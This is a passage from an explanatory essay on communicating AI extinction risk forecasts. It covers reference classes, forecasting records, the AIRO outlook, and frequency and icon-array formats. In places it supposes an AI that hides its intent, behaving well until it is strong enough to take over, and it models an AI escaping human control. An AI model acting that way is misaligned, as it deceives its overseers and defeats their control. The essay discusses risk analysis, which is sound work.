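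One remedy is to use extinctions that someone survived to study, such as those of several other human species. Freitas-Groff cites an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord that the Neanderthals' time on Earth implies a yearly extinction risk of about 5 in a million. This is a useful check on the risk from natural dangers such as disease and climate, but it doesn't cover the risk from AI, which the Neanderthals never faced.

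### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody has justified any particular figure with past cases, theory or a forecasting record.

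Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015 had no precedent, but Tetlock argued that it still belonged to wider classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction far more unusual than a Greek exit. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

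The species class can test whether greater intelligence is enough to make one species destroy others, even if it can't supply a believable percentage. Freitas-Groff points out that many arguments for doom are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to animals as well. If greater intelligence were enough, the other great apes should have caused extinctions too.

Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large asteroid hits. They can also estimate how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI's abilities relate to the chance of losing control of it.

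Forecasters are left to rely on their own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on extinction risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on ordinary questions) put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

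Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is hard to tell from scores whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that he says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which is better.

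This result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, and all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 800 questions are enough. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of rare events in general. They would still have to assume that forecasters who are accurate on those questions are also accurate about extinction.

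### What follows if there is no good class

A risk isn't necessarily small because there are no statistics on it. Narayanan and Kapoor open with two people who announce, without evidence, an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years, and rightly say that nobody should believe them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead imagines that humanity receives a message from aliens who say they will arrive in a few decades. We would still have no past landings to count, but ignoring the message would be foolish.

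Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development because they expect these to increase the danger. A reader commented that the essay's own scepticism should also make them less confident about what restrictions would do. They answer a similar worry in a footnote, arguing that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates first. It may be fair for governments to place the burden of proof there, but that doesn't show that extinction is unlikely.

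People also change their minds about the risk for reasons unrelated to frequencies. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and he doubted that it wanted anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calls this a first-layer argument, one that comes to mind at once and has well-known replies, which have replies of their own. Reading further led him to take the danger more seriously, though he is still too uncertain to recommend a position.

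Arguments like these rarely establish a specific probability. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong. If each has a 40 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 1 percent. At 60 percent each it is 8 percent, and at 80 percent each it is 33 percent. Someone could find every step plausible and still not know which of these totals to believe. An argument can therefore justify worrying about extinction even if it doesn't show whether the probability is 3 percent or 10.

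It is also unclear whose judgement to prefer. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts, if they had to trust either. But Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts had. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), but OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

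This weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimates, but it doesn't establish the experts' higher ones. Whether a powerful AI kills everyone depends on more than how soon someone builds it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that people who predicted AI's abilities well have done much worse on politics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens with AI.

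### Can small losses tell us about total loss?

Harford suggests looking at observable harms, since we might learn something about larger losses of money or life from smaller ones. His example is the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which he calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it on 11 September 2026.

AIRO asks four leading AI models for the probability of various disasters and publishes the median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first results gave a 0.47 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and 6 percent by the end of 2050. The individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and a panel of human experts who answered a similar question gave 2 percent. AIRO updates its forecasts weekly,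 which may explain why Harford's figure for 2050 was lower, at less than 5 percent.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with a short rationale. This automates the forecaster's judgement but does not supply a new class of cases to count, so the resulting probabilities are not frequencies.

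AIRO's questions about smaller harms are still useful, because we will know the answers to some of them within a few years. A model that predicted those harms well would have a record on damage from AI, which is more relevant to AI extinction than a record on elections. But the questions mix different kinds of loss. AIRO treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so a cyberattack could reach that level without killing anyone.

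Other researchers count harms that have already happened. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 reported incidents by cause, severity and other features. The reports come largely from the media, which TIME notes are a noisy source.

To get from such a list to extinction, a researcher has to assume how quickly incidents become rarer as they become deadlier. A common assumption is a power law. Among incidents that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x would be

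(10 / x)^α,

where a larger α means that very deadly incidents are rarer. If α is 0.5, about one such incident in 28,000 would kill 8 billion people. If α is 1, only one in 800 million would. With just thirty incidents to go on, and a best estimate of 0.75, the data would be compatible with both values.

Freitas-Groff tried this kind of extrapolation when, by his estimate, AI systems had killed people in at most a few dozen incidents. One method implied that AI was more likely to kill 8 billion people in a single year than through all the AI companies since 1982 combined. He attributed this to the sparse data and warned readers to be very sceptical of the results.

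More data would help only if the same process caused both the small losses and the large ones. That holds for asteroids, because a large rock falls for the same reasons as a small one. It may also hold for some AI disasters, such as cyberattacks that get steadily worse. But an AI that meant to take over might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so a low count of earlier incidents would not show that the risk was low. A high count could make the risk look greater than it is, since accidents show engineers what to fix. Investigations of plane crashes are one reason flying is now so safe.

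## How natural frequencies and icon arrays help, and what they require

Many specialists in risk communication advise doctors to replace percentages with counts or pictures. If a side effect has a 30 percent chance, a patient might hear that 3 in 10 patients have it, or see ten figures with three coloured red. Most of the evidence for these formats comes from medicine, where the numbers are usually based on counts of patients. Some of the best-known results also involve a calculation that people don't have to do when they hear a single forecast.

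### Counts, pictures and natural frequencies

"3 in 10" is another way to write 30 percent. "A 3 in 10 chance of rain" leaves the reference class as unclear as "a 30 percent chance of rain" does. "3 in 10 patients" names the class, but so does "30 percent of patients".

An *icon array* is a grid of identical symbols, some of them coloured to show a share of a stated total. Unlike a bare "3 in 10", it displays the seven patients without the side effect as prominently as the three with it.

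*Natural frequencies* are counts made by sorting a single group of cases. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten of them had a disease, and eight of those ten had a particular symptom. So did 95 of the 990 people without the disease. The doctor took people as they came and didn't decide in advance how many sick and healthy people to include, so her counts reflect how rare the disease is.

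Many writers use the term "natural frequencies" more loosely. The medical review *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), for instance, applies it to any statement that something will happen to "X out of 100 people like you". That wording names a reference class but gives only one count. Natural frequencies in the strict sense are useful because they show how several counts relate to one another.

### A medical test in whole numbers

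Suppose a 40-year-old woman has a positive mammogram at a routine screening. One percent of women her age who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 percent of women with cancer and for 9.6 percent of women without it. To find the probability that she has cancer, we can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(cancer given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078.

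The answer is about 8 percent, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 out of 100 doctors estimated it to be between 70 and 80 percent.

Natural frequencies give the same information as counts:

- 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer.
- 8 of those 10 women test positive.
- 95 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive.

Of the 103 women who test positive (8 + 95), 8 have cancer. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 out of 103, or 7.8 percent.

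This calculation takes one addition and one division, with no decimals to multiply. The reader doesn't need to use the cancer rate of 10 women in 1,000, because the other counts already reflect it. If cancer were more common, the 8 would be larger and the 95 smaller.

Whole numbers alone are not enough. Suppose researchers tested 100 women with cancer and 100 without. About 80 of the first group and 10 of the second would test positive, and a reader might conclude that 80 out of 90 women with a positive test, or 89 percent, have cancer. That figure would be far too high for routine screening, where only 1 percent of women have cancer, because the researchers chose a sample in which half do. These counts are frequencies but not natural frequencies, and a reader would have to put the 1 percent back into the calculation to get the right answer.

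### How much natural frequencies help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, each in two versions a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact and the student reached it by a valid method. Students solved 16 percent of the problems stated in probabilities and 46 percent of those stated in natural frequencies. In a shorter version of the problems, which stated directly how many people tested positive, they solved 28 and 50 percent, respectively.

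A second study tested whether naming the reference class was enough. Fifteen students in Konstanz solved problems that gave either the probability for one person or percentages of a group, such as "1% of women". They gave 66 correct solutions out of 540 with the single-person probabilities and 60 out of 540 with the group percentages. Naming the class can tell people what a percentage is a share of, but it doesn't make the arithmetic easier.

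Other researchers have found the same advantage, but with lower scores. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of many such experiments in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports that they found an average of 4 percent of participants solved the problems when given probabilities and 24 percent when given natural frequencies. About three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

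Weber and colleagues examined people's errors and found that many turned the counts back into probabilities, which made the problem hard again. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* cites evidence that some people are put off by even simple sums. Skill with numbers, or *numeracy*, also matters. When Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, even though the format is supposed to help people who find numbers difficult.

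Psychologists also disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to learn from events they could count, long before anyone invented percentages. Others think the counts help because they show how groups fit inside one another: the 8 women are among the 10, who are among the 1,000. On this view, any format that makes those relations clear should help. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early version of the meta-analysis, found some support for this, since natural frequencies had a smaller advantage when both versions of a problem came with pictures.

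In the latest review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) treat both explanations as partly right. They point out that training and pictures also help people with the probability version, and that a few people solve it without help.

All these experiments tested whether people could calculate a new probability from several others. Someone who hears that there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't have to calculate anything. That person might fail the mammogram problem and still understand what the forecaster meant, or solve it and still believe that a 30 percent chance of rain means rain for 30 percent of the day. The improvement from 4 to 24 percent is therefore little evidence of whether "10 out of 100" would make a p(doom) clearer. The closest evidence comes from rain forecasts,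 where Juanchich and Sirota reported that attempts to clarify the reference class brought slight gains at best.

### What icon arrays improve

The best evidence for icon arrays also comes from medicine. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks*, tested 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 students in Berlin. Participants read about three treatments or screenings, including aspirin for people with diseased arteries. Some read only that aspirin cut the risk of a stroke or heart attack by 13 percent. Others read that it cut the risk from 8 percent to 7 percent, the same reduction, since 1 is about 13 percent of 8. Half of each group also saw two grids of 1,000 circles, one for patients without aspirin and one for patients with it.

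Everyone then estimated how many patients out of 1,000 would have a stroke or heart attack with and without the drug. People who had seen the grids were more likely to give estimates that implied roughly the right reduction, and the grids helped most among people whose numeracy was low for their age group. Replacing "13 percent" with "from 8 percent to 7 percent" helped even more than adding the grids. The grids showed how many people were at risk without the drug, which the "13 percent" text left out. But they also seemed to help people who had already read both percentages, so the extra information probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

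This experiment tested whether people could compare two risks. In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk*, Price, Carlock and colleagues (2022) studied something closer to a single forecast. Students played a game in which they chose whether to try to defuse a bomb. They won 10 points if they succeeded and lost a larger number if it exploded. With a 10 percent chance of explosion and a loss of 40 points, a player should try, because the average result is a gain of 5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). With a loss of 140 points, the average result is a loss of 5, so the player should pass.

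Some players saw the chance of an explosion as a percentage and others as an icon array. In two experiments, with 88 and 113 students, the arrays did not significantly improve scores, but players took fewer risks when the red icons were scattered than when they were grouped at the bottom. A third experiment suggested that scattered icons made an explosion seem more likely. The students presumably knew what 10 percent meant in a game they played 75 times, so the arrays may have added little.

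Icon arrays are not always better than other graphics. *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women* found that a grid of 100 human figures was the graphic people most often interpreted correctly. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found little research showing that icon arrays work better than other graphs for people who struggle with numbers or charts. It cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

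In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) searched 17 earlier reviews for lessons for climate forecasters. They concluded that icon arrays and bar charts improve understanding, and that numbers work better than words such as "likely", though combining the two may be best. Twelve of the 17 reviews were about health, and most of the research came from Europe and North America. Craig and colleagues warn that climate risks differ from health risks in ways that may limit how far the lessons apply. Extinction is even less like the medical cases, because it has no equivalent of a doctor's earlier patients.

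They also note that people who hear a probability for a period of time often think the risk is greatest at the end of it, a mistake that an ordinary icon array would not correct. Someone who hears "more than 10 percent within the next decade" might therefore imagine the danger arriving in 2036, although the forecast covers every year until then.

### Formats that make a risk feel larger or smaller

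Changing the format can also change how serious a risk seems. In Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, people judged a psychiatric patient to be much more dangerous when they read that "2 out of 10" such patients would be violent than when they read "20%". In the follow-up study, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues thought the counts called up more frightening images than the percentages did.

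Counts can also calm people, as the psychiatrist who prescribed Prozac found with his patients, who had misunderstood the percentage. Icon arrays can make a risk seem smaller too. In a second experiment, Galesic and colleagues described fictitious cancers using either numbers or icon arrays. When people saw arrays, they rated the danger lower (9.1 on a 15-point scale, compared with 10.3 for numbers) and thought screening was less helpful. One likely reason is that the arrays drew attention to the people who would not die of the cancer.

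Even two counts that express the same probability can feel different. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked Italian adults to rate how likely various medical outcomes seemed. Each person saw only one version of the number.

| Outcome | Rating for "1 in X" | Rating for the same chance with larger numbers | Scale |
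|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria on a trip to Kenya | 3.8 (1 in 200) | 3.1 (5 in 1,000) | 1–7 |
| Hepatitis A on the same trip | 3.9 (1 in 200) | 2.9 (5 in 1,000) | 1–7 |
| A child with Down syndrome | 7.5 (1 in 12) | 6.2 (10 in 120) | 11 points |
| A child with Down syndrome | 7.4 (1 in 10) | 5.6 (10 in 100) | 11 points |
| The same, with an icon array | 5.9 (1 in 10) | 6.0 (10 in 100) | 11 points |

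The researchers named this the *1-in-X effect*. It seems to depend on the number 1, because people gave similar ratings to 3 in 48 and 10 in 160. The 1 may make it easier for people to imagine themselves as the person affected, but nobody has established the cause. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not remove the effect, but showing them an icon array did. The array lowered the ratings for "1 in 10" to about the level of "10 in 100", so Pighin and colleagues suspect that "1 in 10" makes the risk seem larger than it is.

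The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, repeated the test five times and found no significant difference three times. When they pooled their results with the original ones, covering 1,131 people, "1 in X" raised the ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. People with high numeracy were no less susceptible.

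The 1-in-X format can also affect decisions about money. In Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, participants received £1 and could either give up 5 pence or take a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound. The average loss was the same, but fewer people took the gamble when they read "1 in 20" than when they read "5 in 100". The effect persisted when an icon array was included, so icon arrays may be a less reliable remedy than the earlier experiment suggested. It disappeared when the certain loss rose to 7 pence, which made the gamble clearly better value.

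Other experiments have found the opposite bias. When people can win a prize by drawing a red jelly bean, many prefer a tray with 10 red beans out of 100 to one with 1 out of 10. Galesic and colleagues cite a study in which people thought a cancer that killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people was deadlier than one that killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is almost twice as high. Pighin and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that people in that study had seen the totals only at the start of the session, so they may have lost track of them. Researchers don't yet know when a large count will seem more alarming and when "1 in X" will.

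A newspaper that changed "10 percent" to "1 in 10" might make the number more frightening without making it clearer. Similarly, if people in an experiment on p(doom) who read "1 in 10" worried more than those who read "10 percent", that wouldn't show that they had understood the forecast better.

### Displays that turn a forecast into possible outcomes

The formats so far show how often something happens. Many forecasts instead cover a range of possible values, such as a bus's arrival time or a candidate's vote total. Several designers have tried to turn that range into outcomes people can count.

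In *When (ish) Is My Bus?* (2016), Matthew Kay and colleagues developed the *quantile dotplot* for bus passengers. It divides a forecast into equally likely outcomes and shows each as a dot on a scale. Suppose a plot has 20 dots for possible arrival times, and three fall within the next eight minutes. A passenger who needs eight minutes to reach the stop can count the dots and see that the chance of missing the bus is 3 in 20, or 15 percent. People's estimates of such chances varied slightly less with dots than with a smooth curve.

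Dotplots can also improve decisions. Michael Fernandes and colleagues (2018) paid people according to how well they chose when to leave for a bus. With a plot of 50 dots, participants' choices were worth 97 percent of the best possible average payoff, about five percentage points more than the choices of people who saw no information about uncertainty. This result is better than the bomb game's, perhaps because the dots showed a range of arrival times instead of a single probability, which a percentage could express just as well.

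*Hypothetical outcome plots* use animation instead. Each frame shows one possible result, and more likely results appear more often. If a candidate is ahead in about seven frames out of ten, a viewer can infer that the candidate has roughly a 70 percent chance of winning. Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar (2015) found that people judged how reliably one quantity would exceed another much more accurately with these animations than with error bars, the lines that mark a likely range. For most questions about a single quantity, the animations were no better than error bars.

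Viewers don't always use these displays as their designers intend. In a later experiment by Alex Kale, Kay and Hullman, many people estimated the distance between two averages and converted it into a probability, even when an animation showed them the probability more directly. Readers of election forecasts make a similar mistake when they treat a high chance of winning as a big lead.

Election forecasters adopted some of these ideas after 2016. For the 2020 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight showed readers maps, each with one simulated result, and a cloud of balls that represented many more. During the 2022 midterm elections, Fumeng Yang and colleagues tested four displays on 1,327 Americans for *Swaying the Public?* (2023). One was an animated dotplot in which balls fell through rows of pegs, as in the game Plinko. The forecasts heightened people's emotions and increased their trust,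 and a simple dotplot raised trust the most after the election. *In Dice We Trust*, which reports the group's later experiments with simulated elections, also found that trust held up best with dotplots and short written summaries.

Those election results are mainly about trust rather than understanding. A reader might trust a forecast more because it looks careful but still confuse the chance of winning with the margin. The bus experiments are better evidence that people can use the displays, because the researchers could compare each answer or decision with the correct one.

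### What each symbol has to stand for

All these formats need a denominator, such as the 1,000 women who attend a screening in the mammogram problem or the 20 or 50 equally likely arrival times in a bus dotplot. Before choosing a denominator, a forecaster has to consider whether the audience can picture it and whether the evidence supports it.

The two can conflict. Meteorologists can count both days and model runs, but in the rain studies many people found it hard to imagine a share of days, and some mistook the model runs for forecasters. When people don't recognise the denominator, they can swap one misunderstanding for another.

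An icon array can give people a denominator they can picture even when no evidence supports it. Anyone can draw 100 figures and colour ten red, and the grid will look the same whether the ten comes from a trial with thousands of patients or from a guess. The experiments on icon arrays don't show whether readers would notice the difference, because participants had to take the numbers as given.

A bus company can compare its dots with actual arrival times, and a hospital can check its icons against patient records. The designer of an icon array for any other forecast must also be able to say what one icon represents and what evidence determines how many to colour.

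## What could 10 out of 100 count in an extinction forecast?

A communicator who restates "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" as "10 out of 100" first has to decide what the 100 things are.

| What to count | What the communicator would say | What the sentence needs to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined worlds | "Imagine 100 worlds like ours. AI kills everyone in 10 of them." | a credence of 10 percent |
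| Forecasts | "Of every 100 events this forecaster gives a 10 percent chance, about 10 happen." | a long record of scored forecasts |
| Model runs | "AI kills everyone in 10 of 100 computer simulations." | a model that simulates extinction |
| Experts | "Ten of 100 experts expect AI to kill everyone." | a survey |
| Sides of a die | "The risk is the same as rolling a 1 with a ten-sided die." | a credence of 10 percent |

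No published experiment appears to have compared these sentences, so the rain studies support only guesses about how people would understand them.

### Imagined worlds

The woman in Athens came up with the denominator herself when she imagined 100 lives, with rain tomorrow in 30 of them. Gigerenzer and colleagues thought she understood the essence of the official meaning. An extinction forecast of 10 out of 100 could likewise count imagined worlds, but nobody can observe how many of them end in extinction. The forecaster chooses that number, so the count only restates the forecaster's belief.

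Much of a forecaster's doubt about AI is probably *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. The phrase "like ours" suggests *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance, because it implies worlds that start out the same and differ only in luck. If extinction depended entirely on whether a certain training method works, for example, the method would work in all of 100 worlds exactly like ours or in none, so the count of extinctions would be 0 or 100. To get 10, the forecaster has to imagine 100 worlds that fit everything she knows and seem equally likely to her, with the method failing in 10 of them.

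Imagined worlds have one real advantage, which is that a forecaster can sort them as the doctor in the mammogram problem sorts patients. Recall the two people who both gave extinction a 10 percent chance but disagreed about superintelligence:

- The first expects superintelligence in all 100 worlds. It kills everyone in 10 of them.
- The second expects superintelligence in only 20 worlds. It kills everyone in 10 of those 20.

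A listener can see immediately from the counts where the two disagree. The counts are natural frequencies in the strict sense, and the listener must combine several numbers, so the mammogram experiments give some reason to expect this format to help.

Sorting the worlds also shows when a forecast depends on a condition. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. All 100 of his worlds must therefore have neither. If 40 of every 100 worlds he considers possible meet that condition, AI kills everyone in 28 of those 40, and a listener can't tell from his figure what happens in the other 60.

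Many people found "days like tomorrow" hard to picture, and they might find worlds even harder. Some might think the worlds are planets that astronomers have observed. The word "imagine" should help prevent that misreading, and so should adding the sentence "Only one of these futures will happen, and nobody knows which."

### The forecaster's other forecasts

For rain, Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed telling the public what happens "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction". The equivalent for extinction would describe the forecaster's calibration on other questions.

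A forecaster needs a long record to support a claim like "10 out of 100." If a forecaster had given 100 events a 10 percent chance and 10 of them had happened, the long-run rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percent.

A longer record would not solve the main problem, which is that the record covers other kinds of event. Two forecasters could both have good records and still disagree widely about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate on these questions, although the AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI had been about eight times the superforecasters'. Participants' accuracy also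 did not correlate significantly with how likely they thought extinction was.

This is unlikely to change soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy in the field is slow and that proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The sentence is easy enough to follow, but a listener might assume that the other events were also catastrophes, or that the record proves the extinction figure. A communicator could prevent both mistakes by separating the record from the forecast: "She has given 200 elections, wars and product launches a 10 percent chance, and 21 of them happened. She also gives a 10 percent chance to AI killing everyone, which is a very different kind of question." This wording is accurate, but the listener learns about the forecaster and little about what the 10 percent means.

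### Runs of a model

Americans did better at interpreting a rain forecast when the correct answer referred to an "ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" instead of days. Explaining an extinction forecast in the same way would require a model that produces a comparable ensemble, and no current AI risk model does.

Some models are close in form to an extinction forecast. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. An extinction forecast also needs to cover what the AI does after reaching them.

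*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate the harm from an attack by splitting it into parts, such as the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. The result might be that damage exceeds a certain sum in a certain percentage of runs.

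The researchers have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, though they designed it to also cover loss of control of AI. They call quantitative modelling of AI risk "still in its infancy" and say it is hard to validate because there is little data on harm that AI has caused.

Unlike a weather ensemble, such a model gets its count from probabilities that experts supply. Suppose experts give a 50 percent chance that an AI system escapes human control by 2036, and a 20 percent chance that it then kills everyone. A computer that simulates both steps will produce extinction in about 10 of every 100 runs, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the experts raise the 20 percent to 40, about 20 of every 100 runs will end in extinction. A million runs would give a steadier percentage but no new evidence about AI.

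Weather models also contain judgements, but they start from measurements of the atmosphere and apply the laws of physics, and meteorologists can check the results every day. An accurate statement about AI would therefore have to be worded "in 10 of 100 simulations based on experts' guesses". Murray and colleagues argue that models based on such guesses are still useful for finding out where people disagree. That is a good reason to build one, but it doesn't justify presenting its runs as observations.

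The wording would probably cause new confusion too. Some people would mistake the runs for forecasters, as some did in the pilot study for *Not as gloomy as we thought*. The word "model" is also ambiguous in a forecast about AI. AIRO gets its probabilities by asking AI models for forecasts, so a reader could think "10 of 100 model runs" means that somebody asked a chatbot 100 times and it predicted extinction 10 times.

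### Experts

"Ten of 100 experts expect AI to kill everyone" is probably the easiest of these sentences to understand. People who heard rain forecasts interpreted the percentage as a share of meteorologists without being prompted, and Americans who rated several interpretations found the one about meteorologists easier to understand than the one about days. But the share of experts who expect extinction is a different quantity from the probability of extinction.

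Suppose a survey of 100 experts produced these answers:

| Number of experts | Credence in extinction by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 20 | 0% |

The average credence is (5 × 90 + 25 × 20 + 50 × 1 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 10 percent. Only 5 of the 100 experts think extinction more likely than not, 30 put the chance at 10 percent or more, and the median credence is 1 percent. A journalist could honestly report any of these four numbers, and each would give readers a very different impression.

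Answers to real surveys are lopsided in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who answered one question in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That mean does not mean that 16 out of 100 experts expect it. The question's wording also matters, since the medians for the survey's three questions about extinction were 5 or 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

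Listeners may also treat a forecast given as a count of experts as a vote. If 95 out of 100 experts do not expect extinction, many people will conclude that it won't happen, even if 25 of those 95 put the chance at 20 percent. A communicator with survey results can still use a count if it is clear what the experts believe, as in "30 of 100 experts think the chance is at least 10 percent."

### Dice, revolvers and bags of balls

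A ten-sided die shows how large 10 percent is without requiring anyone to imagine other worlds. A revolver with one of its six chambers loaded is more vivid but less accurate, since a one in six chance is two-thirds higher than 10 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Toby Ord estimates the total risk of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points, so using the revolver for AI alone would overstate his figure.

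Both comparisons suggest that the probability is known. Anyone can inspect a ten-sided die and work out that each side has a one in ten chance, but p(doom) estimates from people who study AI differ by a factor of hundreds. The risk from AI also depends partly on what people do, whereas being careful doesn't change the odds of a fair die.

People also tend to avoid bets with unknown probabilities, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 and later experiments confirmed. In the best-known version, many people would rather bet on a jar with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, even if they have no reason to think the second jar has more of either colour. Comparing the risk from AI to a die roll might therefore make it seem more acceptable, by replacing an unknown chance with a known one. This is only a guess, and the thought of a gun might well have the opposite effect.

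A better comparison would be a closed bag of 100 balls from which somebody will draw one. If the ball is red, everyone dies. Nobody has counted the red balls. One person who has felt the bag and read about how it was filled guesses 10, and others guess anything from 0 to 99. The bag is a clumsier comparison than a die, but it conveys the size of the estimate and the disagreement about it.

### A picture of worlds instead of people

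Suppose a newspaper illustrated the forecast with an icon array of 100 human figures, ten of them red. If the figures stood for humanity, the picture would show a tenth of humanity dying (the amount reading), while the text described a 10% chance that everyone dies.

Each icon can be a single human figure when the risk is medical, because one patient can have a side effect while the next does not. Everyone shares the same fate in an extinction forecast, so each icon has to represent all of humanity.

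A designer could draw ten rows of ten circles, each standing for one way the next decade might go. Ninety of the circles would contain the same small crowd of people, and the other ten would be empty. No circle would contain half a crowd, so a reader could not easily conclude that a tenth of humanity dies. The caption might read:

*Each circle is one way the next ten years could go. The forecaster thinks all 100 are equally likely. In the empty circles, AI has killed everyone. Only one of these futures will happen. The number of empty circles is the forecaster's own judgement, not a count of past events.*

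The circles with people in them should be a neutral colour, not a cheerful green, because some of them would represent futures in which AI had killed a billion people or taken control of society. For Hubinger's "more than 10 percent", the caption would have to read "at least ten empty circles". It is probably safer to group the empty circles than to scatter them, because scattered icons seemed to make an explosion feel more likely in the bomb game. Grouped circles are also easier to count.

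Printing several forecasters' grids side by side, with one, ten and fifty empty circles, would make it hard to believe that the numbers came from counting. Very low estimates would need grids with more circles. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by AI before 2100 is less than half a circle out of 100. In a grid of 1,000, it would be about four circles, compared with 30 for the AI experts.

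### What researchers have tested

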